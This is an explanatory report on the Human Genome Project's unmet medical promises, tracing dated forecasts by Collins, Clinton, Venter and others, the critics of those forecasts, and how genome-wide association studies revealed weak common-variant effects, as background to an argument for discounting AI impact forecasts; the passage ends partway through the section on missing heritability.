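# The Human Genome Project's medical promises and why biologists cite them against AI forecasts

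## The genome project and the argument drawn from it

The Human Genome Project, an international research effort that ran from 1990 to 2003, produced the first sequence of the human genome, the complete DNA of a human being. Its leaders, and the heads of government who announced its results, said the sequence would soon transform the diagnosis and treatment of disease. The scientists finished ahead of schedule, and the price of reading a genome later fell steeply, but for many years most patients saw little change in their care. Some biologists and physicians now cite these unmet medical promises as a reason to discount forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will quickly cure disease or transform the world. This report calls their argument the genome comparison.

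### DNA, genes and disease

DNA, the molecule that carries genetic information, is shaped like a twisted ladder. Each rung is a pair of chemical units called bases. Biologists write the four kinds of base as the letters A, C, G and T. A pairs with T, and C with G, so the letters on one side of the ladder determine those on the other. One set of human DNA has about three billion letters across 23 chromosomes, and most cells hold two sets, one from each parent.

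A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as instructions, usually for making a protein. The cell reads the letters in groups of three, and nearly every group stands for one of 20 amino acids, which the cell joins into a chain. The chain folds into a protein, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. The *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022), from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), puts the number of protein-coding genes in humans at about 20,000 and the protein-coding share of the genome at about 1.5 percent. Some of the remaining DNA helps regulate genes, and other parts have no known function.

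A variant is a place in the genome where people's DNA differs, often by a single letter. The great majority of letters are the same in everyone. A one-letter change inside a gene can put the wrong amino acid into a protein or cut the protein short, but most such changes are harmless. Only a very small subset of variants contributes to health and disease, according to NHGRI's *Human Genomic Variation*.

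Sequencing means establishing the exact order of the letters in DNA. The genome laboratories broke the DNA into fragments, read each fragment, and used the overlaps to work out how the pieces fitted together. The result is a very long string of letters. Researchers have to find out separately what each gene does and which variants cause harm.

Geneticists distinguish between diseases caused by a fault in one gene and diseases with many contributing causes. Cystic fibrosis is a single-gene disease, which a child develops after inheriting a faulty copy of the gene CFTR from each parent. Mucus builds up in the lungs and pancreas, leading to breathing problems, infections and poor digestion. If both parents are healthy but carry one faulty copy each, each of their children has about a one-in-four chance of having the disease. Sickle cell disease is inherited in the same way, while one faulty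 copy is enough to cause Huntington's disease.

A common complex disease, such as type 2 diabetes, results from many genetic variants, each with a small effect, together with environment and lifestyle. Genetics Home Reference's *What are complex or multifactorial disorders?*, a guide from the US National Library of Medicine, counts heart disease, diabetes and obesity in this group. NHGRI's *Complex Disease* explains that the individual contributions are often so small that scientists have difficulty separating them. It also cautions that no genetic disease is truly simple, because no gene acts in isolation. Even so, a genetic test can confirm or rule out a suspected case of cystic fibrosis, whereas for heart disease a person's DNA gives at most a probability.

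### From the first plans to the finished sequence

Scientists began to discuss sequencing the whole human genome in the mid-1980s, when many of their colleagues thought the idea unrealistic. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences outlined the goals in 1988. According to NHGRI's fact sheet *Human Genome Project*, the goals included sequencing the genomes of several other organisms, and the list eventually ranged from the bacterium *E. coli* to the mouse. Two US agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Department of Energy, formally started the project in 1990. They told Congress that it would cost about $3 billion and end by 2005.

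James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, was the project's first leader. Francis Collins, a physician and geneticist, took over in 1993. Twenty universities and research centres in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and China did the sequencing. They formed the International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium. The Wellcome Trust, a charity, led the British part. At a meeting in Bermuda in 1996, the consortium's members agreed to release their data to the public quickly and without restrictions.

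In 1998 the project gained a commercial rival, Celera Genomics, led by the biologist Craig Venter. The consortium first mapped large overlapping fragments of the genome and then sequenced them. Celera skipped the map. Its scientists broke the whole genome into small pieces at random, sequenced them, and used a computer to reassemble them, a method known as whole-genome shotgun sequencing. Celera began on the human genome in September 1999 and read the DNA of five people. Venter gave this account at the June 2000 ceremony recorded in the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000). He also said that Celera's parent company had invested more than $1 billion in Celera and in the automated sequencing machine that both teams used. The consortium sped up too. Collins told the same audience that it had done most of its sequencing in the previous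 15 months and could now read 1,000 letters per second around the clock.

The two sides announced their results together on 26 June 2000, with President Bill Clinton in the White House and Prime Minister Tony Blair on a satellite link from London. *The Human Genome Project's legacy is still yielding new advances*, a Tech Brew retrospective that includes interviews with several participants, describes the joint announcement as a negotiated tie. About a month before the ceremony, the consortium had many fragments of the genome but had not assembled them. Jim Kent, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote 20,000 lines of code in four weeks to do so.

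By then the consortium had a draft that covered about 90 percent of the genome and had more than 150,000 gaps. The consortium published it in *Nature* in February 2001 as *Initial sequencing and analysis of the human genome* (2001), and Celera published its own version in *Science*. Celera had combined its data with the consortium's, which were free for anyone to use (NHGRI, *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Publishes Sequence and Analysis*, 2001). At the time, scientists estimated that humans have 30,000 to 35,000 genes, well above the present figure.

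On 14 April 2003 the consortium declared the project complete, more than two years early. The sequence then covered about 92 percent of the genome, with fewer than 400 gaps. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) gives a higher figure of 99 percent, but only for the regions that contain genes, at an accuracy of 99.99 percent. The two figures are compatible because the missing DNA, which the machines of the time could not read reliably, was mostly repetitive and contained very few genes. A later group, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, announced in March 2022 that it had filled the remaining gaps.

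The usual cost figure, roughly $3 billion, was the projected budget for 15 years of work, which included other organisms, new technology, studies of human disease and research on ethics as well as the human sequence. NHGRI estimated in 2001 that the working draft alone had cost about $300 million worldwide. In 2003 it put the total for the project at $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, somewhat below the plan. Exact accounting was difficult across so many funders, but most people who have examined the cost agree on the order of magnitude.

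### Capability claims and impact claims

Around 2003 the leaders of genomics were making two sorts of statement about the future, and the genome comparison depends on keeping them apart.

A capability claim is about what a tool can do. In its 2003 announcement, NHGRI called for technologies able to sequence any person's entire genome for less than $1,000. Anyone can test such a claim by ordering a sequence and checking its errors and price. The goal was far off at the time, but by 2022 NHGRI could report that newer machines sequenced a human genome in a single day for less than $1,000. The project's own targets for the share of the genome sequenced, accuracy, budget and completion date were also capability claims.

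An impact claim is a prediction about what a tool will change in the world, and by when. Clinton made one in June 2000 when he said that genome science would revolutionize the treatment of most human diseases. Checking his claim requires finding out whether patients get a diagnosis sooner, whether they receive treatments that would not otherwise exist, and whether fewer of them die. It also requires estimating how much of any change came from the genome sequence, since medicine improves for other reasons too.

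In the speech that the White House published, Clinton listed the steps between sequencing the genome and treating patients. Researchers would have to identify every human gene, discover what the genes and their proteins do, and then turn that knowledge into treatments, which biotechnology companies would bring to market. Success in sequencing does not determine how long the later steps will take. Some measures of progress fall between sequencing and treatment, such as the number of known human disease genes, which rose from fewer than 100 in 1990 to more than 1,400 in 2003. Finding these genes is a larger advance than making sequencing machines cheaper, but patients do not benefit until somebody uses the knowledge.

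### The genome comparison, premise by premise

The people who apply the argument to AI word it in different ways, and often in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists with strong credentials promised that a real technical advance, the sequencing of the human genome, would transform medicine within about two decades.
2. The technical advance came.
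3. The transformation of medicine mostly did not arrive on time.
4. Current forecasts about AI resemble the promises about the genome.
5. Therefore, people should discount the forecasts about AI.

The promises came from scientists who understood the field, so they can't be dismissed as the claims of uninformed journalists or salesmen. Collins had helped to find the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989 and led the project for a decade. Venter had built the competing effort. If they misjudged what their own work would do for patients, then expertise in building a tool is a weaker guide to its effects than one might assume.

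It matters just as much that the advance really came. The genome comparison is an argument against claims about a technology's impact, not a claim that the technology failed. A person can therefore use it against AI forecasts while accepting every capability claim that an AI company makes, including its reported test results.

The premise about delay is qualified by "mostly" and "on time", so it allows that some patients benefited early and that many more may benefit later. Peter Donnelly, a geneticist and emeritus professor at Oxford who heads the company Genomics, takes roughly this position. He told Tech Brew that his field had for many years "overstated the impact" of the project on people's health, but that he expected a really big impact over the next five or ten years. In the same article, Gene Robinson, a biologist at the University of Illinois, said that science has made strides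 with single-gene diseases and cancer treatment, but that complex diseases have proven harder than researchers expected.

The argument depends on the claim that AI resembles the genome project, usually in three ways. In both cases, the forecasters are insiders with a stake in the work, the tool does something remarkable, and the forecast moves from what the tool can do to what will happen in hospitals or society at large by a given date. The argument places AI in the same reference class as the genome project, meaning the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how likely a new case is to turn out a certain way.

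"Discount" in the conclusion can mean several things. In the mildest reading, a person who hears that something will happen in five years should expect it to take longer. In a stronger reading, they should think it less likely to happen at all. In the strongest, people should give no weight to what AI developers say about the effects of their products, and should wait for results in patients or in the economy.

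### Two kinds of AI forecast

Critics use the genome comparison against two quite different predictions. One is that AI will, within a few years, produce cures for diseases that medicine cannot cure today. This prediction is close in subject matter to the promises about the genome, which were also about cures and named some of the same illnesses, including cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

The other forecast is that AI systems will soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, for instance because someone uses them to make a biological weapon or because people lose control of them. Like the first, it starts from a claim about capability and makes a dated claim about impact, but the impact is harm. The genome project also raised worries in 2000, when Clinton and Venter both warned of genetic discrimination and Venter cited a poll in which 46 percent of Americans expected the project's effects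 to be negative. But the argument relies on the slow fulfilment of the project's promises of better health. Anyone who uses the genome comparison against warnings of catastrophe therefore has to hold that the feared effects of a new technology are subject to the same delays as the hoped-for ones.

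## What was promised, 1986–2003

The medical promises predate the project. In March 1986, four years before the US agencies formally started work, the virologist Renato Dulbecco argued in *A Turning Point in Cancer Research* that cancer researchers should stop searching for genes piecemeal and sequence the whole human genome. Dulbecco had shared a Nobel Prize for work on viruses that cause tumours. He had already suggested the idea to colleagues, who approved but did not act on it, so he wrote it up for *Science*, which many of them read.

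Dulbecco argued for sequencing the genome because biologists didn't know which genes drove the later stages of cancer. They had found oncogenes, which can start a cell on the way to becoming a tumour, but natural cancers then pass through many more stages. With the full sequence, researchers could make a probe (a piece of DNA that sticks to its match) for every gene and see which genes were active in which cells. Dulbecco thought the sequencing might take five years if laboratories could work 50 times faster than they did then. He wrote that knowledge of the genes "might lead to a general cancer cure", but only if the later stages had common features in all cancers. His own work gave some evidence against this, since neighbouring parts of a single rat tumour had differed in the markers he measured. Elsewhere he was less cautious, and expected the new knowledge to feed "rapidly" into treatments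 in many fields.

Walter Gilbert, a Harvard biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize for a method of reading DNA, supplied one of the project's best-known images. In "A Vision of the Grail", an essay in the collection *The Code of Codes* (1992), he imagined someone pulling a compact disc out of a pocket and saying, "Here is a human being; it's me!" The technical claim was fairly modest, since it required only that a laboratory read and store a person's DNA sequence. Critics objected to the implication that the sequence amounts to the person.

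Around 1988 Michael McGinnis, director of the US Office of Disease Prevention and Health Promotion, predicted that most people would be getting genetic profiles by 2000. He expected health care to improve dramatically, because people who knew their own risks would change their habits far more readily than people who heard general warnings. *Medicine and Society*, an article in a journal for family doctors, revisited the forecast in February 2000 and found that genetic testing in primary care had changed little since. In 1998 the president of the American Society of Human Genetics had expected primary care to take up such testing "soon". In February of that year John Bell, a professor of medicine at Oxford, told British doctors in *The new genetics in clinical practice* (1998) that genetics might let them define common diseases by mechanism instead of by clinical appearance, with profound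 effects on the choice of treatment. He expected wide use of predictive tests in healthy people within a decade.

### A patient in 2010

Francis Collins's *Shattuck Lecture — Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (1999) contains the most detailed forecast of genomic medicine, the use of a patient's or a tumour's DNA sequence to predict, diagnose or treat disease. Collins delivered the lecture to the Massachusetts Medical Society on 8 May 1999, when about 15 percent of the sequence was available. He thought many health workers were probably still puzzled about how genetics would affect their daily practice, so he described an imaginary consultation set in 2010.

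The patient is John, a 23-year-old graduate who has smoked a pack of cigarettes a day for six years. A medical examination for a job found a high cholesterol level, 255 milligrams per decilitre. An interactive computer program takes his family history, and his doctor notes heart attacks on his father's side and his father's death at 48. After a second program explains the benefits and risks of genetic testing, John agrees to 15 tests for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent, but declines ten for illnesses they don't know how to prevent. The clinic sends off a cheek swab and gets the results within a week. A doctor and a specialist genetic nurse go through the conditions for which his risk differs from the general population's by more than a factor of two.

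| Condition | John's risk relative to the population | His lifetime risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.4 times | 7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.3 times | 10% |
| Coronary artery disease | 2.5 times | 70% |
| Colon cancer | 4 times | 23% |
| Lung cancer | 6 times | 40% |

Based on the results, John's doctor prescribes a preventive drug regimen matched to his genes, which can bring his cholesterol and risk of heart disease down to normal. He will have a colonoscopy every year from age 45. The lung cancer figure frightens him into joining a support group for smokers at high genetic risk, and he quits smoking.

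Collins's forecast depended on a few genes having large effects. John's lifetime risk of 40 percent was six times the average, which implies an average of about 7 percent, so his test separates him sharply from other people. Collins attributed each result to between one and three genes, and he marked three of the genes in his table as hypothetical. He also assumed that a patient would stop smoking because of a laboratory report, as McGinnis had a decade earlier.

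Collins qualified the scene with many cautions. He called it a "formidable task" to identify the genetic part of diseases that come from environment, lifestyle and the small effects of many genes. In a diagram of the steps from gene to treatment, he put new drugs and gene therapy (the repair or replacement of faulty genes) at the far end, saying they would generally need many more years of intensive research. He also gave an example of a test that was not ready, for hereditary haemochromatosis, a disorder in which the body stores too much iron. Some people with the faulty gene never fall ill, and doctors could not tell from the test which patients would. The disease otherwise looked ideal for screening, because it is common, a change to one DNA letter accounts for most cases, and doctors can treat it simply by drawing blood. Collins also warned that most primary care practitioners had not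 had a single hour of formal training in genetics. He closed much more boldly, telling the audience that the genetic revolution in medicine was under way.

The Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention responded that Collins's scenario was optimistic about the data that would exist by 2010. Learning how each variant affected health would require studies that followed large numbers of people, and the office saw little investment in such studies.

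### The White House, 26 June 2000

At the ceremony for the draft sequence, Clinton said that "in coming years" doctors would "increasingly" be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "by attacking their genetic roots". He gave no more specific date. He said it was conceivable that his listeners' grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation. According to the White House transcript, he also joked that Blair's baby son had just gained about 25 years of life expectancy. Blair called the sequence a revolution in medical science whose implications would "far surpass even the discovery of antibiotics". The White House press release, *President Clinton Announces the Completion of the First Survey* (2000), promised "a new era of molecular medicine".

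Venter said that about 2,000 Americans died of cancer each day, and that the genome work and the research that would follow it created "at least the potential" to bring cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes". Collins, the other scientist who spoke at the ceremony, named no date. He said he had been at his sister-in-law's funeral the day before. She had died of breast cancer, and the new knowledge had come too late for her.

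Collins gave dates within the hour, at a press briefing whose transcript the White House (2000) also released. A reporter reminded the scientists of what the president had just said about almost all human diseases, and asked when the big breakthroughs might start. Collins predicted that within ten years "we will have the potential of offering any of you" a test for inherited risk of common illnesses such as diabetes, heart disease and high blood pressure. "Perhaps in another 15 or 20 years", he said, there would be "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine", because all the drug companies were investing in targets taken from the genome. (A drug target is the molecule, usually a protein, that a drug is meant to act on.) "Another" could mean 15 or 20 years after 2010, but in his next sentence he spoke of the therapies "15 or 20 years from now", which puts the deadline between 2015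 and 2020. By then, he said, treatments for cancer and mental illness would aim much more precisely at the molecular fault. "So count on this happening," he added, and then asked for patience, hard work and a lot of funding.

Venter answered the same question more cautiously than he had spoken at the ceremony. He said nobody could predict which diseases would see breakthroughs first. He hoped for results in the next few years, but said the diseases people care about most could take longer because scientists would have to work out how some 50,000 genes act together. He said that interpreting the sequence would take most of the century, and that a single human genome was "not all that useful" until researchers could compare it with the genomes of the mouse and other species.

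Clinton also hedged a little, calling the achievement only a starting point and using the weak word "conceivable." But he and Blair left out the two cautions that mattered most for patients. The scientists expected tests to arrive years before treatments, and they expected common diseases to be harder than rare ones because genes are only part of the cause. Clinton's list of curable diseases began with the common ones. Venter's hedge about cancer, "at least the potential," hardly weakens a sentence that ends in zero deaths. Collins later told Big Think that he hoped he had never promised an overnight change in clinical medicine, and the transcript supports him on that narrow point.

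### Dates in the medical journals

Eight months after the ceremony, Collins presented his forecast to doctors in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* (Collins and McKusick, 2001), written with Victor McKusick, a founder of medical genetics, and published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA). They expected genetic prediction of disease risk and drug response to reach the medical mainstream "in the next decade or so", and designer drugs aimed at the molecular pathways that a disease disrupts to follow soon after.

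In *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, an adapted version for NHGRI, Collins, McKusick and Jegalian were more specific. They thought predictive tests for many common conditions were "likely" by 2010, and people could then lower their risks through check-ups, diet or drugs wherever an intervention existed. By 2020, doctors would routinely use genetic tests to choose among many drugs (pharmacogenomics), and gene-based drugs for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness would be coming onto the market. Laboratories would probably catalogue the faulty genes in every tumour, and doctors would use this molecular fingerprint to choose the treatment.

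Collins and his co-authors also reported that researchers expected five to ten genes, "and perhaps more", to contribute to diabetes, each raising the risk slightly. They were optimistic that scientists would begin to find genes for some of the most common illnesses within five to seven years. They admitted that gene therapy had suffered a series of disappointments, but they could point to a successful drug, then called STI-571. It was designed to target the protein that causes chronic myelogenous leukaemia, a blood cancer, and had shown dramatic results in early trials. That cancer has one central cause, a fusion of two chromosomes, so it was a much easier case than diabetes.

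Collins made the forecast with the latest date, an average lifespan of 90 years by 2030, which the Progress Educational Trust reported in its news item *Genetic predictions*.

### The promises sorted

The table lists capability claims first. It separates impact claims that had a deadline from those that didn't, because only those with a deadline can be proved wrong. Where the speaker gave only a number of years, the deadline is that many years after the year of the forecast.

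| Kind of claim | Who and when | Claim | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Dulbecco, 1986 | Human genome sequenced | Perhaps five years of work, if sequencing became 50 times faster |
| Capability | Gilbert, 1992 | A person's sequence on a compact disc | None |
| Capability | Collins, 1999 | Draft of at least 90% of the genome, then the full sequence | Spring 2000; 2003 |
| Capability | Collins and colleagues, about 2000 | First genes found for some of the most common illnesses | About 2005–2007 |
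| Capability | NHGRI, 2003 | Any person's genome for less than $1,000 | None |
| Dated impact | McGinnis, about 1988 | Genetic profiles for most people, with dramatically better health care | 2000 |
| Dated impact | Bell, 1998 | Wide use of predictive tests in healthy people | 2008 |
| Dated impact | Collins, 1999 | A battery of risk tests and gene-matched preventive drugs in primary care | 2010 |
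| Dated impact | Collins at the White House briefing, 2000 | Tests for inherited risk of common illnesses | 2010 |
| Dated impact | Collins at the same briefing | "Complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" | 2015–2020 |
| Dated impact | Collins and McKusick, 2001 | Prediction of disease risk and drug response in mainstream medicine; designer drugs soon after | About 2011 |
| Dated impact | Collins and colleagues, about 2000 | Drug choice by genetic test for many drugs; gene-based drugs for common diseases; a fingerprint of every tumour | 2020 |
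| Dated impact | Collins, reported by Progress Educational Trust | Average lifespan of 90 years | 2030 |
| Undated impact | Dulbecco, 1986 | A general cancer cure, if cancers share common features | None |
| Undated impact | Clinton, 2000 | A revolution in most, if not all, human diseases | None |
| Undated impact | Blair, 2000 | Implications far beyond those of antibiotics | None |
| Undated impact | Venter, 2000 | Potential for zero cancer deaths | "During our lifetimes" |

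The heads of government appear only in the last group. Most of the dated forecasts came from Collins, which is why later critics quote him so often. He was also the most careful with his wording. His phrase "We will have the potential of offering" a test is close to a claim about what is technically possible, so a laboratory could make it true by selling a test with no medical benefit.

### The doubters

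Scientists objected to the project from the start, at first mainly over money and priorities. In *The Gift-Wrapped Genome*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg complained that its supporters were popularizing it as the attention-getting Big Science project of the 1990s. He compared it to a military technological fix and observed that people arguing about the project misunderstood each other because they meant different things by it. In *Gene Sequencing*, Liebe Cavalieri criticized two proponents for seeing only good in the plan and leaving out its social and ethical consequences.

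Richard Lewontin, an evolutionary geneticist at Harvard, made a more basic objection in "The Dream of the Human Genome", a 1992 essay in the *New York Review of Books*. He denied that there was a single human genome. People differ at millions of places in their DNA, and the published sequence would be a patchwork from several donors, so it could not serve as a standard of health. Researchers would still have to find out which of the many differences between a sick person's DNA and that sequence mattered, and two people with the same disease might well have different genetic faults.

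Lewontin also rejected Gilbert's picture of the person on the disc. DNA does nothing without the machinery of a living cell, and an organism develops through the interaction of its genes, its surroundings and chance events inside its cells. He therefore argued that the sequence would not give doctors the knowledge of cells and tissues they need to treat disease. A researcher could know a gene's full sequence and have no idea what its protein does in the body. Lewontin added that he knew no prominent molecular biologist without a financial stake in biotechnology, and he predicted a public backlash when people noticed that patients were still dying of cancer and heart disease.

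Much of Lewontin's warning was sound, but he gave too little weight to the sequence as a research tool. Having the sequence makes it much faster to find a gene and design an experiment to show what its protein does, even though the sequence alone does not explain this.

In June 2000, the month of the White House ceremony, the British geneticist Steve Jones published *Genetics in Medicine: Real Promises, Unreal Expectations*, a report for British and American policymakers (Jones 2000). One chapter is titled "DNA Is Simple, But Illness Is Complicated".

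Neil Holtzman and Theresa Marteau developed that thought in "Will Genetics Revolutionize Medicine?", which the *New England Journal of Medicine* published on 13 July 2000, less than three weeks after the ceremony. Holtzman, a paediatrician at Johns Hopkins University, had chaired the Task Force on Genetic Testing, which the genome project itself had set up. Marteau was a British psychologist who studied how people respond to information about their health.

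Their answer was mostly no. They expected genetic information to be useful in rare disorders, where a person with the variant almost always falls ill, but to have limited value for common diseases. The main reason was low penetrance, which means that only some of the people with a given variant ever develop the disease. As a made-up example, suppose that a disease strikes 10 percent of people, and that one person in ten has a variant that doubles the risk. People with the variant then have about an 18 percent chance of the disease, and everyone else has about 9 percent. A test would identify one person in ten as being at higher risk, but four out of five of them would never fall ill, and more than four-fifths of all cases would occur among people without the variant. Some variants have a much stronger effect, such as those that cause inherited breast cancer, but so few people have them that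 they explain only a small part of all cases.

Holtzman and Marteau also doubted that doctors would often be able to fit prevention or treatment to a patient's genes, or that a genetic result would do much to change habits such as smoking. John's case depends on both. Finally, they argued that social conditions, lifestyle and environment account for far more disease than genetic differences do, and that enthusiasm for genetics was drawing attention away from these causes. They concluded that the "genetic mantle" was real but not made of "silks and ermines". In *Genetic Testing* that February, Holtzman had told family doctors that understanding patients' social environment would probably do more for their health than the drugs doctors prescribe.

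Some public-health specialists replied that when several genes and exposures act together to cause a disease, a test for one gene will predict it badly, but a test for the right combination might predict it well, once researchers found that combination. This was a fair answer in principle, but it depended on how many variants were involved and how strong their effects were, which nobody could settle in 2000. Holtzman and Marteau had also set no date, so their phrase "unlikely to revolutionize medicine" is as hard to prove wrong as Clinton's promise.

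Such doubts were respectable at the time. A few months after the two teams published their drafts, the *British Medical Journal* ran a set of papers that Pete Moore's *how clear is the crystal ball?* summed up as "less than euphoric". A House of Commons committee had also raised serious concerns about widespread predictive testing.

### What rewarded strong promises

The project was expected to cost $3 billion, so it needed funding from Congress. In 1988 the National Research Council called for dedicated funding for mapping and sequencing. The Scientist's *NAS Report* records that the biologist David Baltimore urged caution in a keynote address the same month. Supporters did not yet have a proven method. One genome scientist recalled in The Cancer Letter (2001) that it was "really good" that nobody in Congress had asked whether the researchers knew how they were going to do it, and he compared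 the task to Kennedy's promise of a moon landing. Legislators could not judge the sequencing technology, but they all knew people with cancer, and the prospect of a cure gave them a reason to vote for the money. Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003, and at the ceremony Venter thanked its members for record increases, then said that new therapies would require more.

The public project and its rival Celera claimed the same achievement on the same day, so both had a reason to play up the result and little to gain by telling reporters that patients might wait decades. An Associated Press report carried by News On 6 (2000) described a "bitter rivalry" that Clinton had helped to calm. Ari Patrinos of the Department of Energy had brokered the joint announcement in four meetings at his house, beginning on 7 May. The Harvard Crimson quoted Collins in February 2001 as saying that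 "it wasn't a race", but he and his co-authors acknowledged in their NHGRI article that Celera's effort had spurred the public project on.

Celera also had shareholders, and it planned to earn money by helping drug companies interpret its data while putting the basic sequence online free for academic scientists. Venter told the briefing that Pfizer, Novartis and Amgen were among its partners, and that Celera had applied for about two dozen gene patents. The company was therefore worth a great deal only if genes would soon lead to drugs, and in early 2000 investors believed they would. Celera raised more than $900 million by selling new shares that March. Two weeks later Clinton and Blair declared that raw genome data should be freely available to scientists everywhere, and Celera's share price fell by about a fifth in a day.

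The scientists may have been sincere despite these pressures. Collins and Venter had each spent about ten years looking for a single gene. Collins told reporters that a junior researcher could now find the cystic fibrosis gene in a couple of weeks, and Venter said his own search would now take 15 seconds. Since the slowest part of their work had sped up that much, they had some reason to expect the rest to speed up too. But finding the cystic fibrosis gene had not quickly led to a treatment. Ten years after its discovery, the treatment Collins described in the Shattuck Lecture was sodium phenylbutyrate, an existing drug for another condition, which was still in trials.

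## Why the sequence did not explain common diseases

Collins's forecast for 2010 assumed that a few variants have large effects on each common disease, and that these variants are common enough for a routine test to look for them. Many geneticists around 2000 thought most common diseases worked this way, but no improvement in sequencing could make it true. Within ten years they had the tools to check, and they found that common variants affect these diseases far more weakly than the forecast required.

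### The common-variant assumption

Geneticists called this assumption the common disease/common variant hypothesis. In the usual version, relatively few variants, each present in more than 1 to 5 percent of the population, account for much of the inherited risk of a common disease.

There was some evidence that common variants contribute to common diseases. Researchers knew of a common variant in the gene APOE that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, and another in the gene PPARG that affects the risk of type 2 diabetes. Supporters also argued that people today descend from an ancestral population of roughly 10,000, and that variants common in that population are still common. Natural selection removes a variant only if carriers leave fewer descendants, and diseases such as type 2 diabetes mostly develop after people have had their children. Old variants that raise the risk of such diseases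 could therefore have survived and spread around the world.

A common variant can hardly have a large effect on the risk of a serious disease. A tutorial chapter, *Genome-Wide Association Studies*, gives the example of a variant that 40 percent of people have. If it caused a disease outright, nearly 40 percent of people would have the disease. No serious disease is that common, so the variant can only raise the risk a little.

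Some geneticists raised doubts early. Weiss and Terwilliger (2000) published a sceptical paper in *Nature Genetics*, *How many diseases does it take to map a gene with SNPs?* (SNPs are one-letter variants.) Pritchard (2001), in *Are Rare Variants Responsible for Susceptibility to Complex Diseases?*, questioned the usual assumption that natural selection against disease variants is weak enough to ignore. His model included selection, which tends to keep harmful variants rare. If many different rare variants caused a disease, a search for common ones would mostly fail. In 2008, after funders had put large sums into such searches, the review *What Can Genome-Wide Association Studies Tell Us* still called much of the evidence for the common-variant hypothesis equivocal.

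### How a genome-wide association study works

Before these searches began, geneticists mostly looked for disease genes by tracing stretches of DNA through families with several sick members. This had worked well for single-gene diseases, but on 15 June 2000, less than two weeks before the White House ceremony, Risch (2000) warned in *Nature* that it was failing for common diseases. Family studies have little power to detect a variant that raises risk only modestly, because many relatives who carry it stay healthy and many who don't carry it fall ill.

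The alternative was the genome-wide association study (GWAS), which compares variants across the whole genome in people with and without a disease. Researchers begin by genotyping each person, or reading their DNA at chosen places instead of sequencing all of it. They use a chip covered with short pieces of DNA that stick to matching pieces in the sample, and a scanner detects which letters the person has. The chip doesn't have to cover every variant, because parents pass on DNA in long stretches. People therefore tend to inherit neighbouring letters together, and one letter can serve as a marker for others nearby. Kruglyak (1999) estimated from computer simulations that covering the genome would take about 500,000 markers. The chips of the following decade held several hundred thousand to more than a million.

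The researchers then compare cases, who have the disease, with controls, who don't. Suppose they recruit 2,000 of each. Everyone has two copies of each stretch of DNA, so each group has 4,000 copies. At one place in the genome, the letter G makes up 34 percent of the copies among cases and 30 percent among controls. The odds of finding a G are 0.34/0.66, or 0.515, among cases and 0.30/0.70, or 0.429, among controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.2, where 1 would mean no association. For a person whose risk would otherwise be 10 percent, an odds ratio of 1.2 means a risk of nearly 12 percent.

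Next they ask how often chance alone would produce a difference this large. In the example, it would do so about once in 8,000 tries. For a single variant, most scientists would accept that as good evidence, since the usual threshold is one in 20, or 0.05. But a GWAS amounts to about a million separate tests, so at that threshold about 50,000 variants that have nothing to do with the disease would pass. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million, which gives 5×10⁻⁸, or one in 20 million. This keeps the chance of even one false result in the whole study at about 5 percent. The variant in the example falls far short of this stricter threshold. For the same difference to pass, the researchers would need slightly more than 4,000 cases and 4,000 controls.

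Studies need more people to detect variants with weaker effects. Manolio, Collins and colleagues (2009), in *Finding the missing heritability of complex diseases*, give the approximate rule that the required number rises with the square of 1/(odds ratio − 1), so detecting an odds ratio of 1.1 takes about 100 times as many people as detecting an odds ratio of 2. The strict threshold protects against false results, but it also causes a study of a few thousand people to miss most variants with weak effects.

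Researchers also have to rule out differences in ancestry between the two groups. If more of the cases come from one region, any letter that is common there will look like a cause of the disease. They correct for this statistically and then try to repeat the result in other people.

### From the first results to missing heritability

The first clear success, in 2005, was encouraging. Researchers studying age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in older people, needed only 96 patients and 50 controls to find a variant in the gene CFH with a large effect. Experts in the method already had more modest hopes for most diseases. That February, Hirschhorn and Daly (2005) wrote in *Genome-wide association studies for common diseases and complex traits* that each causal gene makes only a small contribution to heritability, the share of variation in a trait that genetic differences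 account for.

In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a group of British laboratories, ran a much larger test. For each of seven diseases, it compared about 2,000 patients with the same 3,000 controls. It found 24 genetic associations, nine of them for Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut. It found only one for coronary artery disease and none for high blood pressure, two of the illnesses for which Collins had promised tests.

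By 2009 researchers had found hundreds of variants and replicated many of the results. Collins and his co-authors had forecast that the first genes for common illnesses would turn up by about 2007, and that forecast had held up well. But most of the variants multiplied the risk by only 1.1 to 1.5. The pattern continued as the studies grew. By April 2018 researchers had identified almost 5,000 common variants with odds ratios below 1.5 and 111 with odds ratios above 3, according to an NHGRI meeting summary (2019).

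Manolio and colleagues, who included Collins, compared what geneticists had found with what they knew must exist. Researchers estimate heritability by measuring how much more alike close relatives are than distant ones. It describes differences within a population, so a heritability of 80 percent for height does not mean that genes supply 80 percent of any one person's height. The variants discovered by 2009 explained only a small part of it for most traits:

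| Disease or trait | Places in the genome found by 2009 | Share of heritability explained |
|---|---|---|
| Age-related macular degeneration | 5 | 50% |
| Crohn's disease | 32 | 20% |
| Lupus | 6 | 15% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 18 | 6% |
| HDL cholesterol | 7 | 5.2% |
| Height | 40 | 5% |
| Early heart attack | 9 | 2.8% |
| Fasting blood sugar | 4 | 1.5% |

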